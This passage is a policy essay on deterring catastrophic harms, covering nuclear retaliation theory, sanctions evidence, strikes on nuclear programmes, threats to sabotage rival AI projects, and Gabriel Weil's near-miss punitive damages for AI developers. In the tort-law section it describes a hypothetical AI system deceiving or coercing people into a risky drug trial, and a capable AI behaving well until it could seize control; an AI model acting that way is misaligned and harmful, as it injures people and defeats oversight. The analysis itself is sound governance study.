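Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy its targets. The chances of clearing the last five multiply, like the probabilities in the expected sanction. If a force has an 80% chance of clearing each of them, given that it has cleared the earlier ones, its chance of clearing all five is about 33%.

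Submarines are likely to survive an attack because the attacker cannot find them, but they may not receive orders to retaliate, since the attacker can jam their communications or destroy the centers that send the orders. RAND's 1959 *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* calls for a system of control that can survive the attack it is meant to deter, because a country cannot retaliate with its surviving missiles if no one is left who can order their use.

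### Threats that leave something to chance

Weapons that survive an attack make retaliation possible, but they don't give anyone a reason to order it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) suggested a way to deter an enemy despite this problem. A country may be unable to convince an enemy that it would deliberately start a mutually ruinous war, but it can create a real risk that the war will start anyway. Crises put forces on alert, and then a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread movement can lead to war. The enemy has to take that risk into account even if it is sure that both governments want to avoid war.

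Schelling also worked out how large the risk of war has to be to deter an attack. If an unpunished attack is worth 1 to the aggressor, holding back is worth 0 and war would mean a loss of X, then an attack that leads to war with probability π has an expected value of (1 − π) − πX. Holding back is better when this is below zero, which is when π is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + X). If the aggressor would lose 19 times as much from war as it could gain from the attack, a risk of just over 5% is enough.

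A smaller risk of war also reduces the defender's expected loss if deterrence fails. Suppose the defender gains 1 if the threat works and loses 100 in a war, and there is a 10% chance that the aggressor attacks regardless. If an attack is certain to lead to war, the defender's average result is 0.9 − (0.1 × 100), or −9.1, worse than the 0 it would get by making no threat. If an attack carries a 6% risk of war, the average is 0.9 − (0.1 × 0.06 × 100), or 0.3, and the aggressor is still better off holding back.

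The final decision has to be partly outside the threatener's control. A government that says it "may" retaliate can still choose not to, and the enemy can guess which it would prefer. Schelling interpreted Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each of which would raise the chance of a wider war by an amount neither side could calculate.

He was concerned mainly with aggression short of an all-out strike, when both sides still have a great deal to lose. But the idea also applies after a devastating attack. The attacker would have to predict how scattered, frightened and probably furious officers would behave, some of whom might have lost their families in the attack. Even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attacker that could lose its own cities.

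The same reasoning is weaker support for criminal law as a deterrent, because a prison term or a fine is tiny compared with the loss of a country.

### Whether it can be rational to intend it

Philosophers have asked whether a rational person could sincerely intend a retaliation that would do no good. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack or less. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

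Kavka concluded that it would be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out. Intentions are usually good or bad because of the acts they lead to, but this one can itself prevent the attack, in which case nobody has to carry it out.

He then argued that a rational and moral leader could not form the intention at all, because someone who knows there will be conclusive reasons against an act cannot sincerely plan to do it simply by resolving to. Such a leader is "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A less scrupulous leader could still make the threat.

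David Gauthier defended the opposite position in 1984, arguing that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate because of its benefits, it is also rational to act on it when deterrence fails. Dworkin (1985) argued similarly in *Nuclear Intentions* that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Lewis (1984) disagreed in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, arguing that forming the intention and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong.

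In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) raised a difficulty for his earlier view by comparing threats with promises of cooperation. If two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, the one who receives help first would gain by breaking the agreement, but is still better off keeping it than if he had never made it. If a farmer instead threatens to stop repairing a shared lane if his neighbor stops contributing, and the neighbor stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer with no usable lane. He would have been better off never making the threat and repairing the lane alone.

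By this test, it is rational to keep a useful promise but not to carry out a threat that has failed to deter. Gauthier acknowledged that, if the test is correct, his defense of nuclear deterrence was mistaken. He then considered more complex commitments to whole policies. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier moved from a theory that supposedly justified both cooperative assurances and deterrent threats to one that justifies only assurances.

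The puzzle may matter less in practice than in theory, because an attacker has to predict what the victim would do, whether or not it would be rational. Kavka accepted that bluffing will usually be a promising alternative, so real cases that meet all his conditions will be rare.

Lewis thought the case did not fit American nuclear deterrence at all. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles to fire, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Retaliation might be useless, but nobody could be sure, so step 2 of the argument would never be certain. A president who intended to strike back only if it might do some good would still pose a terrifying threat.

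Lewis's answer is persuasive for an attack that leaves part of a country intact. It becomes weaker as the harm approaches total destruction, because less is left to save and there is less doubt about how little is left. It also depends on an enemy whose next move a counterattack could affect.

### Submarines, sealed letters and Perimeter

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. Nuclear states have relied mainly on uncertainty and partial binding.

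Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times since 1969. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" for the commander of each of the four submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgment or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

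This moves the decision to a time when the prime minister is alive and calm, but it does not guarantee retaliation. A prime minister can threaten retaliation in public and forbid it in the letter, which is the bluff that Kavka's example rules out. Spies would find the bluff hard to expose, since only the prime minister need know what the letter says. The commander might also disobey the letter. Still, the weapon would survive an attack, and an attacker would not know what the letter orders or whether the commander would obey it, which may be enough to deter them.

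In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorized certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force also kept a command plane in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could take over if the headquarters on the ground stopped responding. Destroying Washington would therefore not have removed everyone who could order retaliation.

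The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership could switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication with the military command had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting firing orders to the remaining missiles.

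By these accounts, Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker, who could still have decided that retaliation was pointless, although the system is often called a doomsday machine. None of these arrangements guarantees retaliation. Brams and Kilgour objected in 1985 that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment provides that guarantee.

Soviet leaders also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy that had never heard of it. It may instead have helped restrain Soviet leaders, since a leader who trusts that others can retaliate later has less reason to launch missiles immediately on a doubtful warning.

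These systems show that a state can build a sanction to survive the loss of its capital, its leaders and much of its population. The threat may have prevented nuclear war between the great powers, but luck and a wish to avoid war could also explain why none has occurred.

A legislature could copy the idea on a smaller scale by storing inspection records abroad and agreeing in advance that foreign courts may try the country's laboratory directors if its own courts collapse. This would be far cheaper and safer than a retaliatory force. It would also make punishment more likely after a national disaster, though not after one that disabled the foreign courts too.

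A sanction designed to survive its makers is also dangerous. Wohlstetter warned that spreading control of weapons makes accidents more likely. If such a system had a 0.1% chance each year of starting a war by mistake, the chance over fifty years would be about 5%. That risk might be worth taking to prevent a likely attack, but it would be a very large one to take to prevent an unlikely accident.

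### Accidents, unknown culprits and harms that kill everyone

Retaliation works against a state that chooses to attack, but a submarine commander has no one to retaliate against if the disaster came from a careless laboratory in his own country. Schelling argued in a 1960 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that accidents cause wars only by triggering decisions, which deterrence can still influence. But a pathogen that has escaped from a laboratory can spread without anyone deciding to spread it.

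The enforcer also has to know whom to punish. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and scientists can study the debris of a nuclear explosion to help trace the bomb's origin. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could help produce weapons that are much harder to trace, such as pathogens that spread for a long time before anyone falls ill, and could also generate disinformation that hides the attacker. A court can investigate for years or acquit if it is unsure, but launching missiles on a wrong guess would destroy an innocent country. Small groups are also harder to threaten because they have no cities of their own.

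Even a perfectly protected military force could do little to deter a harm that would kill everyone. A submarine crew might outlive people on land by several months, long enough to fire its missiles. But the missiles would only kill people who were going to die anyway, so the threat of firing them would add almost nothing to what the offender already stood to lose.

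## Trade and military threats used before the harm

States can also threaten to punish one another for a dangerous project before it causes harm. If other countries cut off a state's trade or bomb its reactor during a weapons programme, the state suffers the penalty before the weapon exists, so the threat doesn't depend on anyone surviving the weapon's use. To deter the state, other countries must find out in time and be willing to act, and the penalty must outweigh the project's value to the state.

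Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which governments have spent decades trying to keep one another from building.

### How often trade sanctions work

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed economic sanctions to change another state's policies. In 567 cases (40%), states threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

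| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target gave in at least partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Of the 576 successes in the middle row, 262 came before the sender had imposed any sanctions, so counting only imposed sanctions would miss 45% of the successes.

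These rates are weak evidence about states that want a weapon of mass destruction, because 48% of the cases were purely trade disputes. A government may give way over a tariff but not over a weapon that it thinks it needs to survive. In *Ineffective, Immoral, Politically Convenient*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Hanania (2020) argues that sanctions work only when the stakes are small. An older study had found that sanctions were at least partly successful in 40 of 115 cases but, as Hanania recounts, the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40. One of those he rejected was the defeat of Nazi Germany, to which a trade embargo had contributed much less than the Allied armies.

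More recent data are not much more encouraging. The Global Sanctions Data Base, first published in 2020, covers 729 sanctions that states imposed between 1950 and 2016. Their success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

Sanctions can fail even when they do enormous damage. Hanania cites a study of 67 countries in which UN sanctions reduced the target's economic output by more than 25% over ten years. Much of that loss falls on people who had no say in the policy, while the leaders who set it may lose little or even profit from smuggling. The person deciding whether to run the risk can therefore lose much less than the country does.

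Sanctions succeed more often when several states take part. Morgan and colleagues report that, by the strictest definition of success, 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31% of those that one state imposed alone.

The dataset leaves out standing threats, such as the American threat to penalize any country that explodes a nuclear device. Most countries have no plans to do so, and counting each as a success would make threats look far too effective. But without standing threats, the dataset cannot show how many governments gave up a dangerous idea before anyone threatened them individually.

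### Nuclear programmes that never started

Suppose 20 governments are considering a nuclear weapons programme, and the prospect of sanctions persuades 16 of them not to start. The other four go ahead, and sanctions stop one. Imposed sanctions would have a success rate of one in four, although threatened or imposed sanctions had prevented or ended 17 of the 20 programmes. The governments that go ahead care least about sanctions, so sanctions are mostly imposed on the governments they are least likely to stop.

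But if the 16 governments never wanted the bomb, the threat achieved nothing, and the record of imposed sanctions would look the same as if the threat had worked. Researchers need a way to tell these possibilities apart.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of American sanctions deterred nuclear weapons programmes by comparing countries that depended on the United States to different degrees. Countries that relied on American trade, aid or protection had the most to lose. The threat became more credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the government began imposing sanctions regularly. If the threat worked, dependent countries should then have become less likely to start weapons programmes, and the countries that still tried should have been mainly isolated ones.

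Nicholas Miller found this pattern in a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, and also studied American sanctions episodes and the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since. The two it names, Iran and Iraq, depended very little on the United States.

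Sanctions generally failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, traces the exceptions to governments that depended on the United States but had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Such a government can still change its mind when it learns that the threat is real, whereas one that expected sanctions and started anyway has already decided that the bomb is worth them.

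Other researchers largely accept the finding but disagree about how much of it sanctions explain. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald notes that supplier countries were restricting sales of nuclear equipment at about the same time. These restrictions, a form of deterrence by denial, would have reduced the number of new programmes even if nobody had feared sanctions. Andrew Coe adds that the Soviet Union was also working to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

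A threat must also come with a believable promise not to punish a state that complies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries, including Iraq, Libya and Iran, even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. If a government expects sanctions whatever it does, the threat of sanctions gives it no reason to stop.

The history of nuclear weapons is the best evidence that threats between states can prevent a dangerous project from starting. It is weaker evidence that such threats would work for new technologies, because the most capable states often depend least on others. The United States could threaten to withdraw its protection from Taiwan, but no country has similar power over the United States or China, which build the most advanced AI systems.

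### Treaty clauses and certified jurisdictions

Other states can put pressure on a less dependent state by threatening many of its agreements at once. In The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute, proposes an "existential risk sanction clause" for treaties on any subject. The clause would let the other parties suspend their obligations to a state that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. Kohler calls a risk urgent if the cost of reducing it is rising quickly or if it is about to become unmanageable.

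International law already lets states suspend a treaty when another party seriously breaches that same treaty. Kohler's clause would let them suspend a fishing agreement over an unsafe pathogen laboratory. Governments would add it whenever they amended a treaty, and if some parties refused, the rest could replace the treaty with a new one among themselves. Kohler thinks one major power could spread the clause by insisting on it in its own agreements.

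The threat would grow as more agreements included the clause. If a state gains $20 billion a year from a dangerous industry and each suspended agreement costs it $6 billion a year, it would take four suspensions to outweigh the gain. The clause also covers governments that do nothing while a private company takes the risk, and it can be used before a disaster happens.

Before the clause could be used, someone would have to decide that a state had failed to act. Kohler also proposes a separate treaty under which a qualified majority of experts or member states would identify urgent risks. But the clause is meant to work before that treaty takes effect, and until then each government would presumably judge for itself and could use the clause as an excuse to escape an agreement it disliked. States would also have to choose carefully what to suspend, since cutting off cooperation on disease control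 would be a poor response to a dangerous laboratory.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a narrower arrangement for civilian AI. An international organization would certify that a country's government enforces agreed safety standards on its AI developers. Members would not import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or export specialized chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

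Aviation already works partly this way. The United States checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from countries that fail the check cannot add new routes to the United States. Foreign governments therefore have a commercial reason to inspect their own airlines, and American inspectors don't have to examine every aircraft.

The import ban in Trager and colleagues' plan is a punishment, while the chip ban is also a form of denial, because a country without chips cannot easily train a powerful system. Both would work best against countries that need foreign chips and customers. They would have much less effect on a large country that could make its own chips and sell AI at home. Members might also hesitate to ban products their own companies relied on.

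### Strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

When trade threats fail, a state may turn to force. Israel destroyed one reactor in Iraq and another in Syria, and in 2025 it began bombing Iran's much larger nuclear programme. The United States later joined that campaign.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme, though one that had to use a slower technical route. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. The Gulf War that year and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

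In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that international inspectors later judged was very likely an unfinished reactor. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. Syria cleared the site, and there is no sign that it rebuilt the reactor.

Iran's nuclear programme was harder to destroy because it was spread over several sites and had already produced a large stock of enriched uranium. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. The 12-day campaign by Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three other enrichment plants.

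The attacks also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*), which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or told them what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

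Iran said in November that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the Middle East war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. In December its nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorized talks (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). The nuclear chief told the state broadcaster that Iran had the expertise to rebuild the damaged sites.

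There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved closer to a bomb since the strikes. But Stephen N R notes that the IAEA cannot rule out further enrichment or the diversion of material. The strikes probably delayed Iran's programme by wrecking the plants. They also made it harder for other states to tell whether another strike was needed.

These attacks worked mainly by denial, since they destroyed the equipment. It is much harder to say whether the threat of attack deters anyone. Iran went on enriching uranium for years while Israel openly threatened to bomb it. Other governments may have dropped their plans because they expected to be attacked too, but successful threats, like successful trade sanctions, leave little evidence.

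The Israeli strikes on reactors were also easier because they came before the reactors had started up, when bombing them would spread little radiation. Reactors are also large and immobile, whereas a country that has produced enriched uranium can move it by truck. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that similar threats could restrain AI projects. They worried that a state could use very powerful AI to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everybody, so rivals would have reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

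States could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that disrupt the training of a rival's AI system, then move to open attacks on power supplies or data centres, and finally to bombing. If each state expected its rivals to do this, it would avoid a reckless attempt to get ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the great powers were already in roughly this position, and recommended making it more stable. For example, states could make clear in advance how they would respond, and build data centres far from cities.

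Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage might still prevent the harm, so a frightened rival has a reason to carry out its threat. The threat could also deter a state that is convinced its AI is safe, because that state could still lose the project.

The effect of these threats on a race to build the most powerful AI depends on what each state expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the choice as supporters of racing see it. Two states score 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. With these scores, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

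Suppose a state that holds back would sabotage a rival that races, lowering the rival's score from 4 to 2. A state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since 3 is better than 2. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because 2 is better than 0. The threat can therefore keep both states from racing only if each is reasonably confident that the other is not already racing.

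Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these scores only to rank the outcomes, and argue that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers. If they are right, a state has reasons not to race even without the threat of sabotage. A government that doesn't share their view may still need that threat to deter it.

### Hidden projects, unclear limits and short warnings

A state cannot sabotage a project it doesn't know about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if states could see each other's projects well and had good ways to damage them. Both conditions probably hold while the most advanced training needs many thousands of specialized chips, but they may not last. If better methods allowed a small data centre to do the same work, a rival might overlook it among thousands of ordinary ones. The IAEA cannot locate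 an enrichment plant that Iran formally declared to it, and an undeclared data centre that looked like any other could be harder to find.

Developers' systems would also have to be secure against terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to spy on and disrupt. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI, see this as a major uncertainty. Inspections could give rivals information about the systems without leaving them so exposed, but the states would first have to agree to inspections.

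The threat also needs a limit that both sides recognize. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and specialists agree that about 90% is weapons-grade. AI has no comparable measurement. A developer could improve a system in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, until it had passed any limit its rivals might have set.

Governments could use a rough substitute, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It would sometimes be wrong, since some large systems are harmless and some smaller ones may be dangerous. A mild first response, such as a private warning or a brief interruption of training, would make such mistakes less harmful. Uncertainty about the limit can deter a cautious state from approaching it, but may encourage a bold one to keep testing it.

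Even a clear limit would be useless if a project crossed it too late for anyone to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that AI could speed up AI research so much that a decisive advantage would soon follow. A rival would then have to act before the harm occurred, as a prosecutor would, but with less reliable evidence and a greater risk of starting a war.

The rival could attack earlier, while the data centre was still under construction. That would give it more time, but the building might only ever run office software. If the rival waited until training had finished, bombing the data centre would not destroy copies of the system stored elsewhere, just as bombing an enrichment plant does not destroy uranium that has already been moved.

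### A prize worth more than any penalty

A state may think that success is worth almost any risk. Suppose an AI project costs $100 billion and would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. If sabotage would lose the state only that $100 billion, the state goes ahead unless it sees at least a 90% chance that a rival will stop the project. If being caught by a rival would also bring trade sanctions costing the state $400 billion, that threshold falls to about 64%.

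If success were worth $10 trillion, the state would go ahead unless it saw a 99% chance of sabotage, or 95% with the trade sanctions. The sanctions make much less difference here because they are small compared with that gain. They might also lose their force if the project succeeded. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that sums that are enormous today could seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

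The prize may be much less certain than this assumes. Patell and Guest note that a lasting advantage over every rival would require, among other things, reducing the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level, and that this would be technically very difficult. If the state thinks a finished system has only a 5% chance of bringing the $10 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, the prize is worth $500 billion on average. An 80% chance of sabotage would then be enough to deter it, or about 44% with the trade sanctions.

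But doubt about the project also weakens the rival's reason to attack, since a government has little reason to risk a war over a project it thinks will probably disappoint. The threat of attack is therefore most effective when the developer doubts that the project will succeed but the rival thinks it might.

### What the punisher risks

A state that imposes trade sanctions loses trade too, and one that sabotages a foreign data centre can expect retaliation against its own. Each state may prefer to let another act, since all of them benefit if the project stops. Multilateral sanctions have a higher success rate, which suggests that acting together helps, though this may also be because states find it easier to agree on cases where success is likely. A coalition also takes time to form, and could form too late if the warning is short.

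Patell and Guest write that a government could see the risk of nuclear war as worth taking to prevent an existential threat to its sovereignty. This willingness makes the threat of sabotage more credible but also more dangerous. According to Patell and Guest, researchers disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues putting the likelihood high and Burdette and colleagues putting it low.

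Escalation could destroy the governments trying to prevent a catastrophe. A cyberattack meant to spoil a training run might also shut down a power grid, and a strike on a data centre could look like the start of a larger attack. Israel and the United States did not face nuclear retaliation from Iraq, Syria or Iran, but the United States and China could each retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on sabotage, although they expect sabotage to slow AI development.

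Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of causing a global disaster. Sabotage would be certain to stop it but would have a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that would be just as bad, so it would double the danger. If the project instead had a 10% chance of causing the disaster, sabotage would cut the danger to 2%.

A threat can be worth making even when carrying it out would do more harm than good. Suppose ten projects each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, for a combined risk of nearly 10%. If a rival's threat of sabotage deters nine of them and the rival sabotages the tenth, the total risk is 2%. But once the tenth project has ignored the threat, letting it continue carries only a 1% risk, so attacking it would be more dangerous. A developer who works this out may conclude that the rival will back down. Threats to act before the harm can therefore still fail because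 the enforcer would rather not carry them out.

Mild sabotage would be easier to carry out because it is less likely to start a war. States could also reduce the fear that makes an attack tempting. Patell and Guest propose that the United States credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to. Other governments do not know what AI will make possible or what the United States would do with it, so even a modest increase in their confidence might prevent a war. Such promises would do less to reduce the danger of losing control of the AI, which could harm other countries whatever the United States intended.

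These promises are also hard to enforce. States often keep their word because breaking it would damage their reputation and their later dealings with others. A country that had gained lasting dominance would have little to fear from such damage, so its rivals may doubt its promise in advance. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to break its promise, so that nobody would need to punish a breach afterwards.

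## Financial penalties collected in advance

Several scholars accept that nobody may be able to collect fines and damages after the largest disasters. They propose charging companies for the risk itself, while the companies and the government still exist. A company could pay after a smaller accident, or it could owe a tax, premium or fee even if no accident ever happens.

### Damages for near misses

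Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses, which are survivable AI accidents that show a much larger one was possible. The award would reflect the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. The developer is lucky, because a system willing to do this might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

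Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates each plaintiff's punitive damages with a formula:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| S | The punitive damages that one plaintiff receives |
| N | The expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for |
| CP | The plaintiff's own losses |
| CT | The total expected harm that the developer could pay for |
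| EP | How far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe |
| EA | The average of EP across all the injuries that the developer could pay for |

EP is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of an injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. Because of the last fraction, victims receive more money when preventing their accidents would also help to prevent a catastrophe.

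Suppose a developer creates $1 billion of expected harm that it could never be made to pay for, and has a 10% chance of a near miss that would cost its victims $20 million. CT is 10% of $20 million, or $2 million. If the near miss happens, the victims' losses are ten times CT, so with EP equal to EA they receive a total of $10 billion. The developer had a 10% chance of owing that sum, so its expected cost is $1 billion, equal to the expected harm.

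Weil uses CT inconsistently, however. He defines it in the formula as expected harm, but later in the same post he describes estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. Under the second description, CT is $20 million and the award is only $1 billion, so the developer's expected cost is $100 million, a tenth of what it should be.

The drug trial has the same problem. Weil supposes that 100 participants lose $100,000 each, and that deploying the system carries a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. That is enough only if an accident like the drug trial was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, each participant would have to receive $200 million.

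Most of this money would be a windfall for the victims. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses diverting part of it into an AI safety fund. That would not weaken the deterrent, because the developer would pay the same amount.

American courts would probably not make such awards under current law. They generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's losses. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards well above nine times the losses would be acceptable. Weil's drug trial award is 200 times the losses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he conceded that courts are unlikely to change this on their own. He thinks legislatures could remove the malice requirement, and that a statute warning companies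 in advance might also satisfy the Constitution.

### Rare and hidden near misses

The formula partly guards against developers that prevent near misses but leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. If a developer halves the chance of a near miss, CT also halves and the award doubles, so the expected cost stays at $1 billion. But as near misses become less likely, the award soon exceeds what the developer can pay. The table below shows this for a developer worth $12 billion, leaving aside the victims' ordinary damages.

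| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most the developer can pay | Expected cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion | $12 billion | $600 million |
| 1% | $100 billion | $12 billion | $120 million |
| 0% | None | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer can also reduce its chance of facing an award by hiding near misses. If it hides half of them, that chance is only 5%, and everybody else loses the warning. Near misses would be hardest to hide when victims knew that an AI system had hurt them, because the prospect of millions of dollars would encourage them to sue. Hiding them would be easier if the victims blamed bad luck or another person.

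Weil's answer in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* is to weight the award by EP. This helps when some near misses are much more closely linked to catastrophe than others. But the formula divides EP by its average, so it only moves money between victims. If every near miss had an EP of 0.2, the fraction would be 1, and the developer would owe the full amount for accidents that have little to do with the catastrophe.

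Near misses may also be rare. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurance payout. He told AXRP that policies currently pay at most about $10 billion, which would put the limit at $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

Weil points out that the near misses don't have to happen, because developers who think one is likely, and expect to pay for it, will take care beforehand. He adds that even dangerous AI systems could give early warning, for example by pursuing a narrow goal without hiding it, or by trying to seize control and failing. That is plausible for clumsy systems, but a more capable one might behave well until it could succeed, leaving no near miss to sue over. Weil accepts that if such warnings are unlikely,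 governments would need other tools, such as requiring approval before release.

### What juries would have to estimate

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil would have the jury base its estimate on what a reasonable person would have thought when the developer deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known, rather than simply on how dangerous the system looks after the accident.

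The economist Robin Hanson suggested limiting the jury's discretion with a checklist of features that could make an AI accident catastrophic. Damages would rise by a fixed formula for each feature present. Weil told AXRP that this formula seemed arbitrary and many of the features are matters of degree. He expects juries to hear experts from both sides, as they do in other technical cases.

He also argues that juries need to be right only on average, because a developer responds to the award it expects. This holds for a developer that can pay any award. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. A developer worth $12 billion would pay $7 billion on average, because it could pay only $12 billion of the larger award.

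Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such awards would make developers more careful, because they would be so noisy a signal that a developer might do better to spend its money on lawyers than on safety. Weil responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that a jury at least decides after the system has failed in a particular way, whereas a regulator has to judge the danger without that information.

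### Whether AI companies could pay

Near-miss damages work only if developers can pay them. Otherwise, Shavell's judgment-proof problem would arise at the near miss instead of the catastrophe. In December 2025, Trout examined whether AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

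| Company | Could it pay $20 billion? | Trout's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Almost certainly | Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions |
| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Probably not | Small revenues, and assets consisting mostly of staff and know-how |
| Anthropic | Probably not from its own funds | Investors might supply the money if the disaster had not frightened them |
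| OpenAI | Unclear | It was losing billions a year, but investors valued it at $300 billion |
| xAI | More likely than other startups | It had a valuable supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk |

These judgments may already be out of date for the startups. OpenAI's annual revenue grew about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024, and Trout warned that the startups could end up either very rich or unable to pay at all.

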